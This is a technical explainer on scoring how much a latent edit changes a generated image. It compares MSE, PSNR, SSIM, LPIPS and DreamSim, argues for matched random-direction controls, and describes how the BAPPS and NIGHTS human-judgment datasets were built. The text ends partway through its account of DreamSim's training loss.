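# Measuring how much a latent edit changes the meaning of a generated image with DreamSim and other learned similarity metrics

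## Latent edits, image distances and the equal-size random control

A latent edit is a vector added to an internal variable of an image generator to change the generated image. The prompt and the generator's weights stay the same. Some edits make a generated face older, turn its head or put glasses on it. Others change nothing that a viewer would notice. Researchers searching for useful vectors therefore need a score for how much an edit changes the image. A common score is the distance between the images generated with and without the edit. This distance is often a perceptual metric, which is designed to agree with human judgments of similarity. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such metric.

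The distance between the original and edited images is easy to compute, but interpreting it takes more care. Much of that care goes into comparing it with the distance produced by a random latent edit of the same size.

### From random noise to an image

The simplest case is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a neural network G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, I = G(z). It is called adversarial because a second network learns during training to tell G's images from real ones. The possible lists z make up the latent space, and each point in it produces one image. In StyleGAN, a family of GANs, a small network first converts z into w, a list of 512 numbers that controls every layer of the network that produces the image. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) edited StyleGAN images by adding vectors to w.

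A text-to-image diffusion model also begins with random numbers, but it takes a prompt as well and works in steps. A text encoder converts each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers by which a neural network represents something. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the process. A sampler starts from an array of pure noise. At each step, the main network takes the current array, the noise level and the prompt embeddings and predicts which way the array should move, and the sampler moves it a little in that direction. After the last step, a decoder converts the clean array into pixels.

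The main network in Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL is a U-Net, a convolutional design. Newer models increasingly use transformers, as *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) describes. The difference matters for latent edits mostly because it changes which hidden variables can be edited.

*When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole generation process as a function of the prompt p and the starting noise z, which is x = G(p, z) if we leave out the sampler's settings. The function doesn't include the seed, which is an integer that a random-number routine converts into z, so reusing the same seed gives the same z.

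Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step, so the seed has to fix that noise too. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that the starting noise and the edit together determine the image with the deterministic sampler DDIM, while a stochastic sampler also requires the noise from every step.

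*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2026) describes the prompt as selecting a distribution of images and the noise as selecting one image from it. For example, the prompt "An image of an elf" covers both Christmas helpers and immortal woodland beings, and the noise determines which one appears.

### Where the vector goes, and how long it is

All the edits in question have the form

e′ = e + λd

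where e is the internal variable before the edit, d is a direction, and the number λ is the strength. A targeted direction is one that some method has found and that its finders expect to change a particular attribute, such as age. What differs from study to study is the variable that e stands for.

The edited latent can be the starting noise. *JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shifts the noise of FLUX.1-schnell, a fast diffusion model, before sampling begins.

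The latent can be a hidden activation, one of the values the network computes between input and output. Haas and colleagues edit the activations at the narrowest point of a U-Net at every denoising step. A transformer represents the image as a grid of tokens, and an edit usually adds one vector to many tokens at once. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) adds the same vector to every token that leaves a given block, and the full set for the model SD3.5-M has 188 vectors. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector only to the tokens inside a mask, such as those covering a dress.

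Or e can be the embedding of a word in the prompt. Skierś and colleagues take a prompt such as "A picture of a cat" and shift only the embedding for "cat", which is a list of 2,048 numbers in the model SDXL.

The size of an edit is the Euclidean norm of the added vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an edit λd with strength λ and direction d, ‖λd‖ = |λ|·‖d‖, so the norm equals |λ| when d has length one. Otherwise, readers can't tell the size of an edit from λ = 40 without also knowing ‖d‖. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) rescales each direction to unit length for its edits to hidden activations, so the direction determines which way the activations move and the strength determines how far. Along its young–old direction, positive strengths give older faces, negative strengths give faces that are not old, and larger strengths give larger changes.

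The norm of the starting noise gives a scale for judging the size of a push. A list of n independent standard Gaussian numbers almost always has a norm close to √n. For a 512 × 512-pixel image, the noise array of FLUX.1-schnell has 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so its norm is close to 256, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues want the noise to remain ordinary noise after the push. Their pushes are nearly at right angles to the noise, so the new norm is about √(256² + ‖push‖²). If the norm may rise by at most two standard deviations, the push can have a norm of at most 26, roughly a tenth of the noise's norm.

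That figure does not carry over to a prompt embedding or a hidden activation, because typical lengths are different there. Xu and colleagues therefore measure the typical activation length at the chosen block and denoising step, and express strength as a fraction of it. At a strength of 0.15, the vector is 15 percent as long as a typical activation at that block and step.

### Three senses of "change"

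An image distance D(x, x′) is a function that takes two images and returns a number, which is zero for identical images and larger the less alike they are by that function's standard. To measure an edit's effect, we generate x from a prompt and a seed, generate x′ from the same prompt and seed with the edit in place, and compute D(x, x′). We then average the result over many seeds, and preferably many prompts.

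The edited and unedited images must share a seed. Two images of an elf generated from different seeds show different elves, so the distance between them would be large even without an edit. When the seed is fixed, only the edit can make the two images differ.

The meaning of a large D depends on what the function compares. Fu and colleagues note that people can judge similarity at many levels, from color and texture up to the category of an object or the emotional tone of a scene. It helps to separate three ways a latent edit can change a picture.

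- Pixels: the stored color values. Shift a photograph of a brick wall sideways by one pixel and a great many of these values change, though a viewer sees the same wall.
- Appearance: how the picture looks, including its colors, textures, lighting, layout and the pose of its subject.
- Meaning: which objects the picture shows, with which attributes and in which relations to each other. *Graph2Scene* (2026) scores generated scenes on these terms, asking whether the requested elements are present, whether each attribute belongs to the right element, and whether the relations are correct.

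An edit's effect on the pixels can easily differ in size from its effect on the meaning. Haas and colleagues found latent directions that open or close the eyes of a generated face, which alters few pixels but changes what the portrait shows. A warmer color cast changes every pixel, though the scene still contains the same things.

A reported distance should therefore come with a statement of what kind of change it measures. Mean squared pixel difference measures only changes in pixel values. LPIPS, a 2018 metric that compares local visual features, is closer to a measure of appearance than of meaning. According to its developers' analysis, DreamSim depends heavily on foreground objects and semantic content but is also sensitive to color and layout, so its distance mixes meaning with appearance. None of these metrics identifies what changed, so a distance of 0.3 could come from a new hat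 or a new background.

### The matched random control

If adding a direction meant to make people look older produces a sizable distance between the images before and after, that is weak evidence that the direction controls age, because a large enough step in nearly any direction will change the image. Haas and colleagues found that random vectors in their U-Net caused only minor changes at small scales but rapidly degraded the image at larger ones. Almost any metric will give a large distance between a badly degraded face and the original.

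The remedy is a matched random control, which repeats the intervention on the same prompt and seed with a random direction of the same norm. Haas and colleagues compared the directions they had found with random ones, setting the norms equal "for a fair comparison", but they judged the results by eye. Skierś and colleagues used DreamSim to quantify their comparison.

An invented example shows how to read such numbers. The directions have unit length, so strength equals norm.

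| Strength | Distance after the targeted edit | Distance after the random edit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The larger distance, 0.55 at strength 60, is the weaker result because a random vector of the same size changes the image nearly as much. Most of that distance could come from pushing the generator hard in any direction. At strength 10 the images differ less, but the targeted edit moves them four times as far as a random edit of the same size, so edit size can't explain the difference. A study should also report several strengths, since a single one might fall where both edits do nothing or where both ruin the image.

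Skierś and colleagues ran a small experiment with this design. They trained a toy diffusion model on images of single geometric shapes, with a 64-number embedding in place of a prompt. For circles, their method found eight directions to which the model seemed to respond, although the dataset had only six attributes to vary: three color channels, size and two coordinates of position. To test whether the two extra directions were an artifact, they shifted the embedding along each of them and along random directions of equal norm, over 100 embeddings with matched seeds, and measured the mean squared pixel difference. At strength 0.1, the difference was 0.0035 for the extra directions and 0.00058 for the random ones. At strength 0.6, it was 0.0218 and 0.00249. The random edits had about four times as much effect at the higher strength, which might have seemed meaningful without a comparison.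 But at every strength tested, the extra directions had six to nine times as much effect as the random ones. The control was lenient because the random directions had to lie at right angles to all eight directions the method had found, where little response was expected.

There is a simple reason why random directions tend to be weak. For a small edit the generator behaves almost linearly, and the output moves by about λJd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output value changes with each entry of e. For a unit direction d, the length of Jd is the sensitivity along d: how far the image moves per unit step, here under plain Euclidean distance. Zhang and colleagues work out the average squared movement for directions drawn at random from any subspace. Applied to a whole space of n dimensions, their formula gives

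average of ‖Ju‖² = (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / n

where u is a random unit vector and the σ's are the singular values of J, the sensitivities along a special set of perpendicular directions. Now imagine an embedding of 2,048 numbers in which 20 of those directions matter equally and the rest not at all. A typical random unit vector moves the output √(20/2,048) times as far as a step along one of the 20, which is about a tenth. Most of its length goes into directions to which the generator does not respond.

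Comparing edits at the same norm can change the conclusion. Meral and colleagues tried two ways of computing constant vectors to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on SD3.5-M: averaging the differences in activations and fitting the vectors by optimization. On PickScore, a learned score of human preference, the averaged vectors gained 0.952 points and the fitted ones 1.416. Rescaling the averaged vectors to the norms of the fitted ones raised their gain to 1.231, which closed about 60 percent of the gap. On a test of rendering written text, direction accounted for nearly all of the gain, since the component of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the averaged ones kept 96 percent of it.

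Besides having equal norm, the random vector has to enter at the same place, at the same steps and on the same tokens as the targeted one. With classifier-free guidance, many diffusion models run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and extrapolate from the empty-prompt output past the prompted one by a factor w. Meral and colleagues point out that a change in the prompted output is then multiplied by w and a change in the empty-prompt output by 1 − w. At w = 7, the setting Zeng and colleagues used, those factors are 7 and −6. Adding a targeted vector in only the prompted pass and a random one in both passes would therefore be different interventions, even if the vectors had equal norms.

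If the targeted edit changes the image clearly more than its random control does, the generator is more sensitive along this direction than along a typical one. That doesn't show that the direction means "older". Zhang and colleagues choose directions only for moving the output as far as possible, without considering any attribute, and *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) reports that pushing the starting noise along such directions produces visible, structured variation where random pushes do not. Directions chosen this way should change the image more than a random control almost by construction. The two extra circle directions also change the image more than their controls do, although they correspond to no attribute in the dataset.

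Even within a single edit, the image distance can grow without bringing more of the intended change. Xu and colleagues measure separately how well the masked region matches the requested description and how much the rest of the picture changed. In one example, which starts from a picture of a dress and asks for a red one, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the LPIPS distance outside the dress but brought the dress no closer to the request.

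## What pixel distances, SSIM and LPIPS miss

The simplest way to compare an edited image with the original is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel. Engineers have scored compression and transmission this way for decades, and some papers on latent edits do the same. SSIM (2004) and LPIPS (2018) were designed to follow human judgment more closely, but their developers tested them mostly on damaged copies of a picture, such as blurred, noisy or compressed ones. A latent edit can change what the picture shows without damaging it in any of these ways.

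### Mean squared error and PSNR

For two images x and y with N stored values each, the mean squared error is

MSE(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

which is the squared Euclidean distance between the images divided by N. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

PSNR(x, y) = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE(x, y))

Here L is the range of possible pixel values, which is 255 for ordinary 8-bit images and 1 for images scaled to 0–1. A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out that PSNR is useful when images have different ranges but otherwise adds no information to the MSE.

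Suppose a face fills a 32 × 32 pixel square in a 512 × 512 grayscale photograph with values from 0 to 1. One edit replaces the face with something else, changing every pixel in the square by 0.5. The square is 1/256 of the picture, so the MSE is 0.5²/256, about 0.001, and the PSNR is about 30 dB. A second edit keeps the face and brightens the whole picture by 0.05, which gives an MSE of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a PSNR of about 26 dB. By both measures the brightening is the larger change, even though only the first edit changes what the picture shows.

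When an edit removes an object, the squared pixel distance grows in proportion to the object's area and the square of its contrast with whatever replaces it, regardless of what the object is. The sensitivity ‖Jd‖ has the same fault when computed on pixels, so a direction that brightens the whole image can easily rank above one that removes a face.

Wang and Bovik list four assumptions behind the MSE: the arrangement of the pixels doesn't matter, the relation between the error and the underlying picture doesn't matter, the sign of the error doesn't matter, and all pixels are equally important. They give a counterexample to each. For the sign, they added 20 gray levels to every pixel in one copy of a photograph, and randomly added or subtracted 20 at each pixel in another. Both copies have an MSE of 400 on the 0–255 scale, but the first is a brighter photograph and the second is covered in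 noise.

### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) as an alternative in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004). They reasoned that a surface's brightness depends on the light falling on it, while the structure of the objects in a scene does not, so a metric should separate the local pattern from the local brightness and contrast.

SSIM compares small windows at the same location in the two images. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean pixel values in the two windows, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations, and σ₁₂ the covariance, the three terms are

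luminance = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

and the window's score is their product. The constants C₁ = (0.01L)², C₂ = (0.03L)² and C₃ = C₂/2 keep the fractions stable in dark or flat regions. Without them, the structure term would be the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two windows. The usual window is 11 × 11 pixels, with weights that fall off from the center. It slides across the picture, and the average of all the window scores is the SSIM of the image. Identical images score 1, and a window in which light and dark have traded places can score below zero.

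Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the standard deviations or the covariance, so only the luminance term of SSIM changes. In the example above, a window with a mean of 0.5 would have an SSIM of about 0.995 after the brightening. Wang and Bovik give a similar example with a photograph of Einstein. A brightness shift and heavy JPEG compression both produce an MSE of 309, but the SSIM is 0.987 for the shifted copy and 0.580 for the compressed one, which looks much worse.

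SSIM helps much less with the missing face. Only windows that overlap the 32 × 32 square can change, and those are 42 × 42 = 1,764 of the 252,004 windows that fit in the picture, or 0.7 percent. SSIM averages over all the windows, so even if every one of those 1,764 scored zero, the SSIM of the whole image would still be 0.993. It therefore rates both the loss of the face and the slight brightening as almost no change.

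The validation behind SSIM also covered only compression, which did not change what any of the images showed. Wang and colleagues compared SSIM with people's quality ratings of 344 images, all made by compressing 29 photographs with JPEG or JPEG2000. SSIM predicted those ratings better than PSNR and the two other models they tested.

### Small shifts of fine texture

Vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, with values alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, look the same to a viewer after the picture moves sideways by one pixel. But every pixel changes by 0.2, so the MSE is 0.04, which is 16 times the score of the brightening and about 40 times the score of the missing face. The SSIM is about −0.91, close to the worst possible, because the pattern in each window has reversed.

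Shifting a texture with variance σ² produces an MSE of about 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between pixels that far apart. Stripes are an extreme case. In grass, fur or hair, ρ can drop to near zero within a few pixels, and the MSE is then about 2σ², the same as if an unrelated patch of the texture had replaced the first. A latent edit that turns a head slightly will move the hair in this way, so the pixel error there is about the same as if the edit had drawn new hair.

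A small shift can also worsen the scores of an ordinary photograph. Moving the Einstein picture slightly to the right raised its MSE to 871 and lowered its SSIM to 0.404, a worse SSIM score than the heavily compressed copy got. SSIM assumes that matching windows show the same part of the scene. CW-SSIM, a variant that compares wavelet coefficients (measures of local pattern at several scales) and tolerates small displacements, gave the same shifted picture 0.933.

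Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested how small a shift has to be before people miss it. They showed 30 participants pairs of 256 × 256 crops side by side, with one crop displaced by zero to nine pixels, and asked whether the two were the same. Participants called 93.3 percent of identical pairs the same, compared with 80.7 percent of pairs shifted by one pixel, 56.0 percent by two pixels and 10.0 percent by nine. They knew that some pairs contained a shift. In a pilot without that warning, many participants were unsure whether the question was about the objects in the pictures. People could see a shift of several pixels when they knew to check for it, but without the warning it was not the obvious meaning of "different".

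### How LPIPS compares two images

By 2018, researchers who trained networks to produce images were already comparing the results using the hidden activations of image classifiers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested how well such comparisons agree with human judgments and introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Fu and colleagues still described LPIPS as the predominant perceptual metric in 2023, and much of the work on GAN latents relies on it.

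LPIPS computes the distance between images x and y in four steps.

1. Run both images through a convolutional network that someone has already trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet, and record the activations at several layers. Each layer l gives a feature map: a grid of H × W positions with a list of C numbers, one per channel, at each position.
2. Divide the list at each position by its length, so that every list has length one. Call the results f(x) and f(y). This removes the overall strength of the response and keeps the pattern across channels.
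3. Subtract the two lists at each position, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

As a formula, with ⊙ for channel-by-channel multiplication,

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ over positions ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(y))‖²

If all the weights were one, the squared difference at each position would be twice the cosine distance between the two lists. The learned weights, 1,152 of them for AlexNet, let some channels count more than others. The network itself stays fixed.

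Zhang and colleagues fitted the LPIPS weights to people's choices of which of two distorted versions of an image patch was closer to the original. LPIPS computes a distance for each version, and a small auxiliary network predicts the choice from the two distances. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions match people's choices. The weights cannot be negative, because a larger difference in a feature should never reduce the distance between two images. About 80 percent of the weights in AlexNet's first layer ended at exactly zero, compared with 28 percent in the fifth, so the fitted metric ignores most of the early channels, which respond to simple local patterns, and uses most of the late ones.

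### The BAPPS judgments

The human choices came from the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), which Zhang and colleagues built for the purpose. Most of it consists of two-alternative forced choices (2AFC) of the kind just described, which people made in about three seconds each on patches of 64 × 64 pixels. The distortions include noise, blur, color shifts, JPEG compression and small warps, alone and in pairs, along with the artifacts of 96 small networks trained to repair or recolor images. A separate test set uses the outputs of real programs for enlarging photographs, deblurring video, coloring black-and-white pictures and filling in missing video frames.

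Each test triplet has five judgments. If four people chose the first version and one chose the second, a metric that picks the first gets 80 percent credit. A typical person would get 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent on the same triplet, because people sometimes side with the minority. Guessing would get 50 percent. The human score is a useful comparison, but a metric could therefore exceed it.

| Agreement with human choices (%) | Traditional distortions | Network artifacts | Real programs | Average of all six test sets |
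|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Squared pixel difference | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| AlexNet features, all weights equal | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned weights) | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |

SSIM did no better than squared pixel difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the warps and shifts in their data, which SSIM was not designed to handle. LPIPS closed a little over 60 percent of the gap between SSIM's score and the human score. Nearly all of that gain came from the classifier's features. Weights fitted to human choices added less than one point on average and 0.3 points on the real programs.

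LPIPS is also steadier under small shifts. Ghildyal and Liu moved both distorted images in each BAPPS triplet sideways, but not the reference, and counted how often this reversed a metric's ranking of the two. On images of 256 × 256 pixels, a three-pixel shift reversed 10.8 percent of rankings by squared pixel difference, 13.7 percent by SSIM and 3.8 percent by LPIPS. Changes to the network, including filters that blur the feature maps before downsampling, brought the LPIPS figure below 2 percent.

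BAPPS also contains a smaller set of judgments in which people saw two patches in quick succession and said whether they were the same. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) used these for a similar test. A two-pixel shift lowered the scores of two older metrics by about 18 points. It lowered the score of LPIPS by about 3 points, or about 7 without the learned weights. The test assumed that the shift would not change people's answers, which is doubtful because Ghildyal and Liu's participants said "different" 44 percent of the time at two pixels.

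### Why patches say little about objects and layout

Zhang and colleagues used small patches of 64 × 64 pixels, partly so that people's judgments would reflect low-level similarity and not what the picture shows. Whole images vary in too many ways for any set of judgments to cover, and people can compare them in more than one respect. For example, a red circle is like a red square in color but like a blue circle in shape.

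The LPIPS weights were fitted to human judgments in BAPPS, which leave out much of what researchers want to know about latent edits. A 64 × 64 BAPPS patch covers 1/64 of a 512 × 512 image and will often contain no complete object. Both alternatives in a BAPPS triplet are processed versions of the same patch, so participants never judged whether a chair facing left is closer to the same chair facing right or to a stool facing left.

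LPIPS responds when an object changes, since its features come from a network trained to recognize objects. But it compares the feature maps position by position. If a dog moves from the left of the picture to the right, LPIPS registers a change in both places and doesn't match the dog's old position to its new one. It also averages over positions without weighting objects by importance, so a small object tends to count for little. The deeper layers soften this effect, because each of their positions covers a larger part of the picture.

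A result in the 2018 paper suggests that more training on BAPPS would not have helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of AlexNet instead of just the 1,152 weights, agreement on the artificial distortions rose from 78.7 to 80.6 percent. On the output of real programs, it fell from 65.3 to 64.3 percent, below the 65.0 percent that the untouched features scored. A change of pose or object is even less like the distortions used in training, such as blur and noise, than the output of those programs is.

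Fu and colleagues argue that pixel and patch metrics miss layout, pose and semantic content, so they collected NIGHTS, a set of human judgments of whole images. On NIGHTS, these metrics agree with people less often than embeddings from large vision models do.

### Same scene, different pixels: the MetamerGen experiment

*Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026), a vision science study, compared PSNR and DreamSim directly on whole scenes. The study aimed to produce metamers, which are images that differ physically but people take to be the same under particular viewing conditions.

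Raina and colleagues' generator, MetamerGen, starts from a viewer's fixations, the points where an eye tracker records the gaze coming to rest. DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, divides the original scene into a 32 × 32 grid and computes an embedding for each cell. MetamerGen keeps only the embeddings of the fixated cells. To approximate peripheral vision, it adds the embeddings of all 1,024 cells from a blurred copy of the scene, made by shrinking the image to a quarter of its width and height and enlarging it again. Two small networks compress the two sets of embeddings into 32 tokens each. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generates a new scene from these tokens, with an empty text prompt. The new scene resembles the original but does not keep its fine details.

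Forty-five people each completed 300 trials. In every trial, the participant looked freely at a photograph until the eye tracker had recorded one, two, three, five or ten fixations. The screen then went blank for five seconds while MetamerGen generated its version. A second image, either the original or the generated version, appeared for 200 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, and the participant said whether it was the same as the first. The photographs contained no people, printed text or clocks, because Stable Diffusion draws these badly enough to reveal that an image is generated.

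Participants said "same" to 29.4 percent of the generated scenes. When MetamerGen used random locations instead of the viewer's own fixations, a separate group of 12 people said "same" to 27.7 percent. The difference was not statistically significant.

Raina and colleagues then compared each generated scene with its original using PSNR and DreamSim. PSNR did not help predict whether people would call a pair "same" or "different", because its values had nearly identical distributions in the two groups. Smaller DreamSim distances, however, went with more "same" answers. Raina and colleagues recommend selecting images by DreamSim rather than pixel distance to control how often people see two scenes as the same.

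The separation holds only on average, though. A regression that combined DreamSim with seven other image features, including texture, depth and CLIP similarity, explained about 4 percent of the variation in individual answers (R² = 0.039). Single yes-or-no answers to a 200-millisecond flash are noisy, so even a very good metric might not explain much more. The paper lists DreamSim as the most important of the eight features, with a contribution to R² of 0.10. That is probably a misprint, because removing one feature can't lower R² by more than the whole model's 0.039. In the corresponding regression for random fixations, DreamSim contributed 0.016 of the total R² of 0.031.

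The experiment also gives no fixed DreamSim distance below which two scenes count as the same. In a follow-up, ten new viewers saw scenes made from the fixated cells alone mixed in with others. They called only 8.4 percent of the fixated-cell scenes "same", but 54.5 percent of the scenes from the full MetamerGen model, compared with 29.4 percent in the main experiment. Raina and colleagues think the poor scenes lowered people's standard for saying "same".

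The conditions favored a metric that tracks the general content of a scene. Participants compared a brief flash with a memory at least five seconds old, so few could have checked exact pixel positions. MetamerGen also never reproduced an original exactly, so the results don't show how people would judge pairs with a very high PSNR, which they would naturally call "same". Within those limits, the study supports using DreamSim over PSNR to estimate whether a viewer would still take an edited picture for the same scene. It provides less evidence about LPIPS, because it compared DreamSim with pixel error.

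### Where pixel and patch metrics are the right tool

In compression, the user wants the original image back. Every departure from it is an error and the two pictures are already aligned, so the objections about shifts and replaced objects seldom arise. The same holds for removing noise from a photograph when a clean copy exists. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026), a survey of measures for systems that transmit text and images, recommends MSE where the aim is close visual reconstruction. It finds LPIPS particularly useful when the receiver generates part of the picture, since the result may look right without matching pixel for pixel. Even in transmission, it warns, MSE doesn't distinguish a small error on a traffic light from a larger one in an empty background.

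MSE also has mathematical advantages, which Wang and Bovik describe, and no learned metric has all of them. It takes little compute, has no parameters to choose, and is easy to minimize because it is convex and has simple derivatives. Errors from independent sources of noise add up, so an engineer can study each source separately.

Pixel error can be enough to measure latent edits when the images are very simple, like the single shapes in the toy model of Skierś and colleagues, where any response to an edit would show up in the pixels. It is also a good check on the procedure. With a deterministic sampler and a fixed seed, an edit of strength zero should give an MSE of zero or nearly zero, and a larger value suggests that something else changed between the two runs.

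Patch metrics suit the parts of an image that an edit should leave unchanged. When Xu and colleagues changed the color of a dress, they used LPIPS on the area outside it. In that area, as in compression, the desired result is the original image, so a shifted background or a new texture counts as a fault.

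## How DreamSim was built and first tested

BAPPS covers damaged patches, and other datasets cover comparisons between broad categories, such as whether a kitchen is more like a giraffe or a beach. Fu and colleagues wanted a metric for the differences in between, such as changes in pose, viewpoint, color, shape or the number of items between two pictures of the same kind of object, which latent edits often produce. They built the NIGHTS dataset (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity) around these differences, then created DreamSim by tuning three existing vision networks to agree with the human judgments in the dataset.

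### The NIGHTS triplets

Each triplet has a reference image and two alternatives, A and B. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated all three from the same prompt, "An image of a [category]", so raters can't choose between A and B by category alone. The category names come from six image-classification datasets and cover objects, flowers, dishes and scenes. Fu and colleagues left out categories such as "man" and "baby" because the model tended to render people badly, so human faces make up less than 0.5 percent of the set.

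Fu and colleagues generated 100,000 triplets and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say which of two images, A or B, was more similar to the reference. The instructions didn't specify which aspects of the images to compare. A session of 50 triplets, ten checks and two practice trials took three minutes on average, or about three seconds per answer. In each check, one alternative was an exact copy of the reference and the other came from an unrelated prompt. About 20 percent of the workers failed at least one check, and Fu and colleagues discarded all of those workers' answers.

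### Ten rounds of voting

Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that are automatic and do not depend on what the viewer knows or believes, which psychologists call cognitively impenetrable. If image A matches the reference in color and image B matches it in pose, workers can reason about which match should count for more, and they may disagree. Fu and colleagues wanted labels that nearly everyone would give at a glance, and they used unanimity as the test.

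Workers voted in up to ten rounds. Each round added one vote to every remaining triplet, and a single dissenting vote removed the triplet. Votes from workers who failed a check didn't count, so a triplet could survive all ten rounds with fewer than ten votes. The second vote removed 18,904 triplets. After five rounds, 43,904 were left. The 20,019 left after ten rounds had about seven votes each.

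The usable part of NIGHTS is a little smaller than the 20,019 triplets the paper reports. The paper gives six votes as the minimum, but its appendix adds that "in practice" the team also dropped triplets with five or fewer votes. The appendix lists 15,941 training triplets and 2,120 test triplets, while two 2024 papers report smaller numbers. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares most of DreamSim's authors, used 13,900 triplets for training. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,824 in the test set. The six-vote minimum therefore seems to have removed another 13 or 14 percent. DreamSim's score of 96.16 percent also fits the smaller test set, since it equals 1,754 correct answers out of 1,824 and no whole number out of 2,120.

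Voting eliminated four of every five triplets. Some were probably near ties, with A and B about equally close to the reference. In others, A must have been closer in one respect and B in another. These differences may be large and obvious, but people don't agree on how to weigh them. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, handle such cases by asking about a named aspect, such as pose or lighting, and using the split of the votes as the label.

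Even the surviving labels are open to dispute. The count still fell by 9 percent between the ninth and tenth rounds, from 22,098 to 20,019, and an eleventh round would probably have removed more.

### The just-noticeable-difference check

People's choices between A and B might depend on how the question was asked, so Fu and colleagues ran a second experiment, a just-noticeable-difference (JND) test, on triplets from the test set. A JND test measures whether a viewer can tell two images apart at all. Workers saw four images in a row, each for half a second with a one-second gap, and then said whether the first and third were identical and whether the second and fourth were. Another image always came between the two being compared, which makes small differences harder to notice. Workers called 20.4 percent of the differing pairs identical.

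Three workers judged each pair, and Fu and colleagues used the majority judgment. They kept the triplets in which workers judged exactly one of the two alternatives identical to the reference. A good metric should give that alternative the smaller distance. Metrics that agreed well with the A-or-B choices also tended to agree well with these judgments, which suggests that the choices did not simply reflect how the question was asked.

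The paper gives inconsistent sizes for this check. The main text and an appendix table give 411 triplets, while another table gives 411 images in 137 samples. Since 137 × 3 = 411, the larger number is probably a count of images. The payments also suggest this. Fu and colleagues paid $156 at $2 per session, which makes 78 sessions. Each session had 48 differing pairs, for a total of 3,744 judgments, of which 20.4 percent, or about 764, were "identical". A majority takes at least two such votes, so at most 382 pairs can have been judged identical, too few for 411 triplets. With 137 triplets, a metric that scores 80 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the check can distinguish a good metric from a poor one but can't rank two good ones.

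### Three networks and one distance

DreamSim combines CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, three vision transformers that other researchers had already trained on large collections of images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as tokens. CLIP learned to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of CLIP. DINO learned from images without captions or labels.

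To compute a DreamSim distance, the software shrinks each image to 224 × 224 pixels and runs it through all three networks. Each network produces one embedding for the whole image, with 768 numbers from DINO and 512 each from CLIP and OpenCLIP. Joined end to end, they form a list of 1,792 numbers. If f(x) is the list for image x, then

D(x, x′) = 1 − cos θ = 1 − f(x)·f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

where θ is the angle between the two lists. Unlike LPIPS, DreamSim compares summaries of whole images, so it doesn't automatically penalize an object for moving across the picture.

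Fu and colleagues found that the combined list could be shortened with little loss of agreement with people. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and kept only the leading ones. Agreement was 95.7 percent with 512 numbers, compared with 96.2 percent for the full list. With a single number, agreement was still 63.4 percent.

### Training on the judgments

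Training uses a hinge loss. Write d(chosen) for the distance from the reference to the alternative that people chose as more similar, and d(other) for the distance to the alternative they rejected. The loss for one triplet is

L = max(0, 0.05 − [d(other) − d(chosen)])

The loss is zero once the rejected image is farther from the reference than the chosen image by at least 0.05, a value called the margin.

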